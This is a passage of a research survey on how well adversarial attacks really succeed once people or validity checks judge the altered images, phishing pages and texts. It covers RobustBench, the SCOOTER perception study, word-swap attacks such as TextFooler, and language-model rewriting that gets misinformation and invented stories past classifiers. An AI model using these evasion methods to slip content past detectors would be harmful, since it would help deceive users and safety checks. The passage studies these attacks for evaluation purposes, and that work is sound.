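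Sen and colleagues had reported a year earlier that distances between a network's internal representations matched human perception less well than pixel norms did. They used only the last hidden layer, while LPIPS combines many layers and rescales them, so both findings can be right.

### The CIFAR-10 record in 2026

The main leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models by their accuracy under attack and still uses the pixel limit rather than LPIPS or human checking. In April 2026, it still listed the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a score of 73.71 per cent. That score covers all pictures, including the 727 invalid ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also lists the model first.

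*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figure, a slightly better 74.97 per cent against AutoAttack. Its model uses a different type of network and did not appear on the leaderboard in April 2026. Such a figure can fall when someone tries a stronger attack. The model in second place on RobustBench scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10.

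The leading scores are so close that invalid pictures could affect the ranking. Removing them raised one model's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, while the best published score had risen by only 3.9 points from 71.07 per cent, the top score before these two models. The same correction would not work for the other models, because AutoAttack produces different pictures for each one. The 727 originals also came from a list of one model's failures, so deleting them for every model would favour that one. A fair comparison would need new human judgements for every model on the leaderboard.

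This may be why no CIFAR-10 benchmark appears to have adopted the proposal by late 2026. Some researchers do check a sample. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people could still recognise more than 93 per cent of pictures from an attack with no pixel limit. Such a check supports the test as a whole but does not remove the individual pictures that fail.

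## Images altered freely and judged by people

Unrestricted attacks change pixels by far more than any pixel limit would allow, for example by recolouring a lizard, smoothing out a background or redrawing a whole scene. Without a limit, no calculation can suggest that a picture still shows the same object or still looks like a photograph, so people have to judge it. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on these attacks in *How Real Is Real?* and found that few researchers had asked people to judge the images, and that none had produced statistically significant results.

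### A contest open to any clear picture

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest between defenders and attackers. A defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker, who can inspect the model, submits any picture, whether altered, newly taken or computer-generated. The attacker wins if human labellers agree that the picture clearly shows a bird and the model confidently labels it "bicycle", or vice versa. To stop models from abstaining on every picture, the rules require correct labels on at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first model to survive 90 days of attacks would win half of the prize money.

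At least three labellers judge each picture, and it counts only if all of them confirm the following:

- It definitely contains one of the two objects and definitely not the other. Labellers may answer "definitely" only if they are confident that no other labeller would disagree.
- The object fills at least half of the picture, and nothing cuts it off or covers it.
- The object is a real bird or bicycle, not a toy, drawing or sculpture. A photorealistic computer image is allowed.

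These rules reject many pictures that people recognise easily, such as a bird partly hidden by a branch, so the contest would miss some of a model's mistakes. They are easier to pass for an attacker who keeps trying. If half of all labellers would be certain about a borderline picture, three labellers would all accept it 12.5 per cent of the time. But a team may submit ten pictures a day. If it submits ten similar ones and labellers judge each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or 74 per cent. Defenders can appeal, and a review board can then ask more labellers.

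The paper is a proposal and reports no attacks. Its rules test only whether the label is valid, because nobody asks the labellers whether the picture was edited. A picture of a bright purple pigeon would count as long as every labeller sees a bird. The rules are closest to the content-constrained rule in Gilmer and colleagues' scheme.

### How SCOOTER tests whether people notice

SCOOTER, a framework Fazlija and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests whether people can tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. In the original plan, 690 people per attack would rate pictures on a slider from −100 to +100. The version published in 2025 and revised in 2026 needs 50 people per attack and gives them five answers to choose from, ranging from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

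SCOOTER started with 2,966 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each showed a single labelled object and no obvious signs of editing, and the target model classified it correctly with high confidence. SCOOTER then ran six published attacks on the photographs. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use AI image generators to change textures, edges or the whole scene.

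Each participant went through three stages:

1. A colour-vision test with five images, all of which they had to answer correctly.
2. Instructions with examples of edited photographs, followed by six pairs of pictures. Participants had to pick out the edited picture in at least five pairs.
3. The main study, with 106 pictures shown one at a time: 50 unaltered, 50 altered by one of the attacks, and six attention checks.

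Three of the attention checks were badly distorted pictures, and three contained a written instruction to choose a specific answer. The team excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. In the end, 346 people rated 17,300 altered and 17,300 unaltered pictures, counting repeats.

Someone who guesses in the second stage has a 7 in 64 (11 per cent) chance of passing, so the stage removes most people who are not trying. It may also remove honest participants who are bad at spotting edits, which would make the attacks seem more noticeable than the public would find them. About a quarter of those who took the second stage failed.

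The team checked for this effect with cAdv by adding seven people who had got only four pairs right. The average rating of altered pictures rose from −1.67 to −1.65. Seven people cannot move an average of 68 very far, but the change implies that their own average was about −1.44, so even they recognised most of cAdv's changes.

### Showing that two sets look alike

An ordinary statistical test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two groups have the same average. If they don't, the groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A researcher could therefore make an attack look imperceptible by recruiting very few people.

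Equivalence testing reverses the assumption. It starts from the idea that the averages differ by more than a set margin, and the data have to rule this out. SCOOTER's margin is 0.2 rating points, and its procedure combines two tests:

- One has to rule out that altered pictures score more than 0.2 points higher than real ones.
- The other has to rule out that real pictures score more than 0.2 points higher than altered ones.

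If both tests succeed at the 5 per cent level, the two sets count as practically equivalent. This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap (the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well) to lie between −0.2 and +0.2.

The invented examples below show how the two kinds of test can disagree. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the study.

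| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test (5% level) | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.99 | Finds no difference | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.44 to 0.54 | Finds no difference | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | Finds no difference | Passes |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Finds a difference | Passes |

If the measured gap is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.30, the ordinary test detects no difference, even though the true gap could be close to a full point. A gap of 0.12 measured very precisely is a real difference, but too small to matter under the chosen margin.

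Failing the equivalence test does not prove a difference, because the study may just be imprecise. A study with a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.30 fails for this reason, even though people may see the two sets as identical.

All six attacks failed SCOOTER's equivalence test, and SCOOTER describes this as statistically significant evidence that people can see the changes. Failing the test does not by itself support that conclusion, but the size of the gaps does, at 1.1 to 2.7 points, or five to fourteen times the test's margin.

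The p-values also support it. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the test's starting assumption is true. The test that had to rule out higher scores for real pictures gave a p-value of 1.000 for every attack. The p-values of two opposite one-sided tests add up to 1, so a test of whether the gap exceeds 0.2 would have given at most 0.0005.

The margin is open to criticism because it is based on how much average ratings vary by chance, not on how large a difference would matter to an attacker or a viewer. The team drew random groups of 50 from the participants in its first three experiments, 50 million times for each attack, and measured how much the average rating of real pictures varied. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, which suggested a margin of about 0.2. The choice does not affect the outcome here, since every attack would have failed even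 with a margin of a full point.

### What people made of the six attacks

| Attack | Fooled the model | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap | Highest possible valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 9.6% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 3.3% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 9.3% |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 4.4% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 12.1% |
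| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 4.0% |

NCF fooled the model on nearly every photograph, but people rated its pictures close to "definitely modified". AdvPP's pictures were the most convincing, though it fooled the model on only about one photograph in twelve.

The last column is not from the SCOOTER team. It follows from the average ratings if a valid picture is one that a viewer rates +1 or +2. Suppose a share q of an attack's ratings are that high. The average is then lowest if all of those ratings are +1 and all the others are −2, which gives q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2. The true average cannot be lower than this, so q is at most (average + 2) ÷ 3. For NCF:

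- share of ratings at +1 or +2: at most (−1.687 + 2) ÷ 3 = 10.4 per cent
- valid attack success rate: at most 0.922 × 0.104 = 9.6 per cent

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower. NCF's raw rate of 92.2 per cent therefore overstates its success at least ninefold if the picture must also pass for an unedited photograph. The limits do not establish which attack has the highest valid rate. AdvPP's pictures were convincing, but it fooled the model so rarely that its valid rate cannot exceed 8.1 per cent under any definition.

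An average can also hide individual pictures that nearly everyone took for real, and an attacker who needs only one picture could use one of those. AdvPP's pictures could include many of these and still average −0.52.

Participants who saw AdvPP's or ACA's pictures rated unaltered photographs lower than the other groups did, and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. When altered pictures are hard to recognise, people apparently begin to doubt the real ones. The gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures is therefore a better measure than the rating of altered pictures alone. For example, SemAdv's altered pictures scored slightly higher than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap.

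More sophisticated attacks were not always less noticeable. SemAdv, from 2018, only shifts a picture's colours, yet its gap was smaller than those of three newer attacks. The team also tested a seventh attack, which has no access to the target model and is designed to make changes that fool many models at once. It succeeded on 3.6 per cent of the photographs, and its gap was still 1.01 points.

The participants never had to name the object, so none of these ratings show whether the pictures kept their labels. A strangely coloured lizard is still a lizard, so it might well pass the labelling test that Brown and colleagues proposed. ACA's pictures are more doubtful because they only vaguely resemble the photographs they replace and often show the main object abstractly.

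### A target that may have forced cruder changes

The target was a hardened model, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4/255. The team chose it because fooling it requires changes beyond the usual pixel limits, which unrestricted attacks are supposed to be good at making. SCOOTER's altered pictures looked more garish than those in the original papers on NCF and cAdv. The team suggests that those papers may have shown flattering examples, or that the hardened model required stronger changes than the ordinary models used in the papers.

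To test whether its results depended on the target model, the team showed the altered pictures to four ordinary models. It then correlated the number of these models each picture fooled with how realistic the picture looked to people. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08. The team concluded that the visibility of the changes was not specific to the hardened model.

This does not answer the objection, because every picture in the comparison came from an attack on the hardened model and already contained the changes needed to fool it. The comparison cannot show how subtle the changes could have been if the attack had only needed to fool an ordinary model. Testing this would require new pictures and new ratings, and the team estimated that the ratings would cost about $1,750 for all six attacks.

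For now, SCOOTER's results are good evidence that these attacks, with their published settings, make noticeable changes when used against a hardened model. They are weaker evidence about attacks on ordinary models, where an attacker may not need such methods because pixel changes too small to notice are often enough.

### Automatic scores and an AI judge

Human ratings cost about $293 per attack, so many researchers use automatic image-quality scores instead. The SCOOTER team calculated eight of these scores for six attacks. On each score, the best attack received five points and the worst received none, so an attack could earn at most 40 points. NCF, whose changes people noticed most, came first with 31 points. AdvPP, whose changes people noticed least, came fifth with 17, and ACA came last with 11.

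The team takes this as a sign that the scores do not reflect human perception. But the number of pictures probably explains part of the odd ranking. Seven of the eight scores compare a whole set of altered pictures with the set of real ones. One, the Fréchet distance, compares the averages and spread of features that a neural network computes, and it tends to be too high for small sets. NCF produced about 2,700 altered pictures and had the best distance, 147. AdvPP produced about 240 and had the worst, 1,865. A fairer comparison would use the same number of pictures for every attack.

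The eighth score, TOPIQ, rates each altered picture against its original, so the size of the set does not distort it in this way. It still gave NCF and AdvPP almost the same average (0.35 and 0.36). The team also compared 15 such scores, including LPIPS, with human ratings of individual pictures. TOPIQ did best overall, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly negative for cAdv.

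Noise in the human ratings can lower such correlations. NCF's pictures received fewer than two ratings each on average, which is too few for a reliable comparison, but AdvPP's received about ten each, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for its low figure. The scores also measure something different from the ratings, because they compare each picture with an original that the participants usually did not see. A picture can differ greatly from its original and still look real.

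The team also gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the participants' instructions and had it rate every picture on the same scale. It rated 96 per cent of real photographs as real. The table shows how many altered pictures it rated as modified.

| Attack | Caught by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 95% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
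| SemAdv | 89% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o largely agreed with people about obvious changes but judged most of AdvPP's pictures to be real. For about five dollars per full set of pictures, it could identify attacks that people would also notice. It could not establish that an attack is imperceptible, because it made most of its mistakes on the pictures for which that claim was most plausible. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare their judgments with human ratings before relying on them.

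### Phishing pages judged on trust

Yuan and colleagues got a very different result with web pages. For three of the four changes made in the laboratory, people caught altered phishing pages about as rarely as unaltered ones. One of the three was a new background, which changes the look of the whole page.

Each participant saw 15 pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and seven of the pages were legitimate. For one group, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. For the second group, four were phishing pages altered in the laboratory, one with each kind of change, and four were real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The laboratory pages had all evaded the researchers' own detector, which caught 98 per cent of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of legitimate ones.

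Participants read a short introduction to phishing and then rated each page's legitimacy from 1 (definitely phishing) to 6 (definitely legitimate), with no neutral option. The screenshots left out the web address, a clue that might have helped people spot a fake.

Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between ordinary phishing pages and those with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background. They concluded that these changes do not make a page more suspicious, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that there is no effect. Equivalence testing is meant to prevent this mistake. Their published standard errors allow a rough check of the conclusion, and the table converts these errors into detection rates, starting from the 51 per cent rate for ordinary phishing pages.

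| Change | Detection rates that fit the data (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Images at the bottom | 46 to 58% |
| Visible password | 50 to 61% |
| New background | 43 to 55% |

With a margin of ±10 percentage points, the pages with extra images and the pages with new backgrounds would pass an equivalence test, and those with a visible password would narrowly fail. With a margin of ±5 points, none would pass. The data therefore support the view that the first two changes have at most a moderate effect, but do not show that any of the changes has no effect.

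People also rarely mentioned a new background or a visible password when explaining their answers. Among explanations that mentioned some part of the page or a general impression of it, 3 of 89 for pages with a new background mentioned the background, and 11 of 137 for pages with a visible password mentioned the password. For pages with added typos, 69 of 93 mentioned typos. Someone may notice a change without writing it down, but the difference between typos and the other two changes is large. Many people who recognised an altered page gave reasons unrelated to the change, such as a request to log in where they expected none.

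Participants may have missed some of the extra images because they never saw them. They caught 58 per cent on pages short enough to view without scrolling, but only 27 per cent on long pages, where the images were out of sight at first. Only two brands had long pages, however, so the difference may come from those brands' pages and not from the images.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 participants screenshots of two legitimate pages and 18 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. The participants, who were not told that the study was about phishing, rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) whether each screenshot showed a web page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5.

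This suggests that people who expect no fraud are easily deceived, but the wording probably raised the scores. Someone could agree that a crude copy of Netflix shows a popular brand's page without trusting it with a password. The study also included only two legitimate pages, so it gives little idea of how participants would rate such pages in general.

Agreement fell towards the end, and Draganovic and colleagues say that participants seemed to grow more suspicious. But the researchers had deliberately put the most convincing pages first and the crudest near the end, so the pages themselves could explain the fall.

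### Whether a picture was altered or a page can be trusted

The SCOOTER participants noticed nearly every kind of change, while the phishing participants overlooked large ones. This is partly because the studies made different comparisons. SCOOTER compares altered pictures with genuine photographs, but Yuan and colleagues mainly compare altered phishing pages with ordinary phishing pages, which are also fakes.

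The altered phishing pages also do badly compared with legitimate pages, as people called them phishing about 50 percentage points more often. Most of that gap exists without any alteration. The group that saw ordinary phishing pages called 14 per cent of legitimate pages phishing, and the gap there was 37 points. The alterations therefore added about 13 points on average, and the pages with typos account for much of that.

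The question people are asked probably also affects their answers. SCOOTER's instructions told participants to look for odd colours and unusually sharp edges, and to count even an ordinary social-media filter as a modification. A leaderboard rewarded correct answers. A participant could therefore rate a picture "definitely modified" without finding it suspicious, since people see filtered photographs every day. Someone judging a web page has to decide whether it belongs to the company it names. A new background is little help in deciding that, because companies often redesign their pages.

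A typo changes far less of a page than a new background does, but people caught most of the pages with typos, probably because they don't expect a large company to make spelling mistakes on its own login page. People are therefore not uniformly more lenient when the question is about trust. How much a change damages trust seems to depend more on what it suggests about the page's author than on how much of the page it alters.

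No study here asked people both questions about the same material, so the effect of the question is an inference. The studies also differed in their participants and attacks, and photographs differ from web pages in many ways. A direct test would show NCF's pictures to three groups, asking the first whether someone had edited them, the second what they show, and the third whether they would trust an advertisement or news item that used them. If the second and third groups answered much as they would for the original photographs, NCF's low ratings would matter mainly to attackers who need to pass off a picture as unedited.

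## Reviews reworded to fool text classifiers

An attacker can change a pixel too slightly for anyone to see, but even a one-letter change to a text is visible to anyone who compares the two versions. Such a change may still fool a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that advises readers to skip the "film" and buy its soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switches the classifier's label from negative to positive.

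### Four constraints on altered text

Because every change to a text is visible, Morris and colleagues defined a successful attack as one that fools the model and meets a set of constraints. They sorted the constraints into four kinds and used Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show how an attack could break each kind.

| Constraint | What it requires | How a change can break it |
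|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "Summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "Summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", and other words are scrambled too |
| Not arousing suspicion | Readers take the text for unaltered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The constraints depend on the attacker, as with Gilmer and colleagues' rules. For example, a student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar.

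Rewording a text without changing its meaning usually preserves the correct label, but not always. If a classifier sorts sentences into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The reverse is more common with reviews, which can lose much of their meaning and still be obviously positive.

### Readers' ratings of two leading attacks

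Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler estimates how much each word matters to the classifier's answer, then replaces the most important words one at a time. GeneticAttack creates many altered versions of the text and keeps altering the most promising ones. The team ran TextFooler against BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and GeneticAttack against an older type of network.

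Paid online workers saw each original review beside its altered version and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack method and review collection, the researchers collected ten ratings on each of 100 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as a minimum. TextFooler changed one review's description of a "riveting" film that offered a "romantic ride" to a "baffling" one that offered a "sappy motorbike".

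In earlier studies, raters often had to say how similar the original and reworded texts were. That question favours word-swap attacks, because people tend to call texts similar when most of their words match, even if the meaning has changed.

The attacks also often introduced grammatical errors and raised readers' suspicion. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's. In a separate test with short film reviews, workers judged 57 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 19 per cent of originals to be computer-altered, a gap of 38 percentage points in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms.

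### The same attack under tighter thresholds

Both attacks already had automatic checks on meaning, but the checks were too lenient. TextFooler represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts a replacement if the two lists are similar enough. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Suppose a word has the list (3, 4), one candidate has (4, 3) and another has (5, 0). Each list has length 5, so the candidates' similarities to the word are 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. TextFooler's minimum of 0.5 would allow both replacements, while a minimum of 0.9 would allow only the first.

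Morris and colleagues set new thresholds from human judgements. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose 0.9 as the minimum similarity between words. For whole texts, they generated altered reviews at minimum similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also added the grammar checker and applied all three constraints during the search.

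The table shows how often the original attack and the tightened version, TFAdjusted, succeeded against BERT. The last three rows come from an ablation, which removes one component at a time to measure its effect.

| Version of the attack | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three constraints tightened | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
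| Tightened, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Tightened, without the threshold for whole texts | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Tightened, without the threshold for words | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop in attack success, and the grammar check caused very little of it. Without the word threshold, attack success on the long IMDB reviews returned to its original level, but on the short reviews it recovered only partly. This is probably because one badly chosen word barely changes the overall similarity of a long text, so the threshold for whole texts misses it.

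Ratings of meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on the short reviews. The gap in suspicion on the short reviews fell to about 18 points.

The success rates under tighter constraints only approximate the success rates for valid attacks. The remaining successes had an average rating near 4, so some must have scored lower, but they still count as successes. The thresholds can also reject replacements that readers would accept in context. Raters often disagreed too, with an average of only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer for the original attacks.

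The drop is consistent with *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, which estimated that almost no successful word-swap attacks were valid. The paper also found that a defence with an extra processing step cut the success rate of leading attacks to below 5 per cent.

### Comparing attacks under equal constraints

TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. TextFooler may have been better at finding effective changes, or it may have benefited from looser constraints, since its minimum word similarity was 0.5 and GeneticAttack's was 0.75. To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints on 1,000 short film reviews.

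| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original ones | 91.1%, with 77 queries per review | 95.0%, with 3,226 queries |
| Tightened | 10.6%, with 27 queries | 12.0%, with 4,432 queries |

GeneticAttack's search did slightly better in both comparisons, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. Under the tightened constraints, the difference of 1.4 points is small enough to be due to chance.

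The second row also helps explain the drop in success. Under strict constraints, TextFooler could fail more often because few valid changes exist or because its quick search misses them. GeneticAttack's search made more than 160 times as many queries but succeeded hardly more often, which suggests that the thresholds left few successful word swaps to find. Neither search could rewrite whole sentences, so the comparison doesn't show whether that would work.

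### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks and did not ask readers whether an altered review was still positive or negative. In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-swap attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first saw five altered reviews and five unrelated originals, one at a time. They chose a label for each review and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared some altered reviews with their originals.

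The table gives the overall results and those for six of the attacks. The last column is an average rating from 1 to 4.

| Reviews | Readers gave the correct label | Readers judged it computer-altered | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
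| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

Readers choosing between two labels did hardly better than guessing on reviews reworded by BAE and CLARE. TextFooler's reviews kept their labels almost as often as the originals did, but readers in both studies doubted that the reviews kept their meaning. Requiring the same meaning is therefore stricter than requiring the same label, and the right rule depends on the attacker's goal. Someone posting fake praise may need only a positive review, but someone spreading a particular rumour has to preserve its content.

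Readers mislabelled 28 per cent of altered reviews, but this overstates the damage from the attacks, because they also mislabelled 11 per cent of originals. Suppose the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share r of reviews and left the rest as clear as before:

- 0.888 × (1 − r) + 0.112 × r = 0.719
- r = 0.169 ÷ 0.776 = 22 per cent

If the damaged reviews instead became so unclear that readers had to guess, the share would be 44 per cent. The true share is probably between the two figures, since an attack can have either effect.

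Overall, readers of these successful attacks gave the correct label 72 per cent of the time and took the text for human writing 40 per cent of the time. By the earlier formula for overlapping shares, they did both in between 12 and 40 per cent of judgements.

Readers judged 87 per cent of the altered reviews with the least clear meaning to be computer-altered, but only 26 per cent of those with the clearest meaning. Suspicion also rose with the number of altered words, but the share of correct labels did not change. The researchers had chosen reviews evenly across different amounts of change, so the averages may not match what the attacks usually produce. They also used only texts of up to 50 words.

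Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were more suspicious of reviews without grammatical errors, but this surprising result may come from an error in coding the answers. On the questionnaire, "yes" meant that the text respected the rules of grammar. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the result is reversed. The figures for individual attacks fit this explanation. BERTAttack reportedly had the fewest texts with errors, yet readers who compared versions said it added errors most often, while CLARE showed the opposite pattern.

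### From word swaps to whole rewrites

Both studies describe older attacks, which replaced individual words to fool BERT and similar models. Attackers can now have a language model rewrite the whole text.

Newer word-swap attacks still often change a text's meaning or make it read badly. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports raw success rates above 99 per cent in many tests. But human judges found that only 7 per cent of the checked texts kept their meaning, while 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent made no sense. All the checked texts came from a fact-checking task, and nearly all targeted one hardened model, so these figures may not apply to the attack's other results. *LBA* (2026) tested film reviews with GPT-4o as the judge, and even the best of five attacks on BERT scored only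 66 per cent for keeping the label and 38 per cent for fluency.

Rewriting a text with a language model seems to preserve its meaning better than swapping words. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) had two linguists compare the two methods. When the linguists had a clear preference, they chose the rewrites for meaning in 64 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and for naturalness in 40 to 59 per cent, so the rewrites had no consistent advantage in naturalness. Because the linguists only compared the two attacks with each other, a preferred version may still have changed the original meaning.

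### Does success still drop?

As of late 2026, the evidence ranges from no drop to an almost complete one. The recent studies with human checks cover personal stories, factual claims and other texts more than reviews, so they do not directly replace the 2020 figures.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a newer relative of BERT trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. People and the language model Llama 3.3 each had up to ten attempts to reword a story so that the classifier changed its answer. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically the original and reworded stories followed from a short summary. Llama's versions scored as well as the originals, but the human versions scored worse, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated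 human attacks and none of Llama's.

The model made invented stories pass as true in 90.6 per cent of cases, but true stories pass as invented in only 4.2 per cent. People managed about 52 per cent in both directions, so the model's rewrites were the stronger attack only for making invented stories pass as true. Some of the model's success came from paraphrasing alone. When it was told to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, 35 per cent of invented stories passed as true after one attempt, compared with 54 per cent when it was told to fool the classifier.

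The check on meaning was fairly loose, since a rewrite could drop a detail that the summary never mentioned and still pass. The researchers excluded 52 of the model's 330 attacks because at least one version was too short. Counting these as failures would lower the model's success rate across both directions from about 54 to 45 per cent.

Success dropped much more in a study of fact-checking models, which compare a claim with evidence. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to rewrite false claims so that a fact-checker would no longer reject them. A rewrite was valid only if it still made the same false claim. In one example, the original gave the wrong year for a film and the rewrite gave the right one, so the fact-checker was right to change its answer.

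To check thousands of rewrites, the researchers used software that splits a claim into its parts, including details such as dates, and tests whether the rewrite keeps each one. The software agreed with expert labels on 87.5 per cent of 400 rewrites. It accepted 40 invalid rewrites and rejected 10 valid ones, so the valid rates below, averaged over five styles of rewriting, are probably somewhat too high.

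| Rewriting model | Fact-checker built on | Raw success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | BERT | 27% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 53% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | BERT | 53% | 10% |

Mistral-7B, the smaller and older rewriter, has a far higher raw success rate, but it loses most of that advantage once invalid rewrites are excluded. As with TextFooler, the higher raw rate came partly from rewrites that were less faithful to the original reviews.

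Results differed more between rewriting styles than the averages suggest. When Mistral-7B was told to leave out or weaken details, excluding invalid rewrites cut its success against the Gemma fact-checker from 78.4 to 0.3 per cent. That instruction is likely to produce invalid rewrites, because a claim without its false detail may be true. When GPT-4.1 made claims more complex, the same exclusion cut its success against the BERT fact-checker only from 57.1 to 51.7 per cent. When it added unsupported details, it had few successes, but all were valid.

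Cen and colleagues also tested whether simpler filters would catch the invalid rewrites. Requiring a text similarity of at least 0.65 lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1's omissions against the Gemma fact-checker only from 41.1 to 40.3 per cent, while the valid rate was 2.1 per cent. A perplexity filter also often missed invalid rewrites, because language models write fluently even when they change a claim. Raising the similarity threshold to about 0.98, the level used for word swaps, might not help, since a faithful rewrite can change most of the words.

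The researchers then had GPT-4.1 restore the original false claim in 40 invalid successes. All 40 passed the check, but only nine still fooled the fact-checker. Many of the attacks had evidently worked because they changed the claim.

### Modern fact-checkers under the same checks

An attack that checks meaning as it goes can still succeed fairly often. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) compares rewriting with four older attacks that swap words or characters, testing them with political claims on three modern fact-checking systems. Every altered claim had to pass the same automatic checks of meaning and readability. Rewriting succeeded in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, and the older attacks in at most 3.9 per cent.

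Part of this difference may come from unequal access to the target systems. The rewriting attack could try each claim up to ten times on the real system, while the older attacks needed probability scores that the systems did not provide, so they had to use a substitute model. Bethany and colleagues point to a version of their attack that never revised its instructions and still succeeded in 15 to 36 per cent of cases. But that version also had direct access, so its results do not show how much the access contributed.

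Nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand. Three people had helped set the thresholds on 200 other pairs, and GPT-4o judged whether the attack's rewrites kept the central claim. The successful rewrites often contained words such as "might" and "reportedly". A false claim that something happened can become true when it is reworded to say only that it might have happened, so a stricter check like the one in *AtomEval* could reject some of these rewrites.

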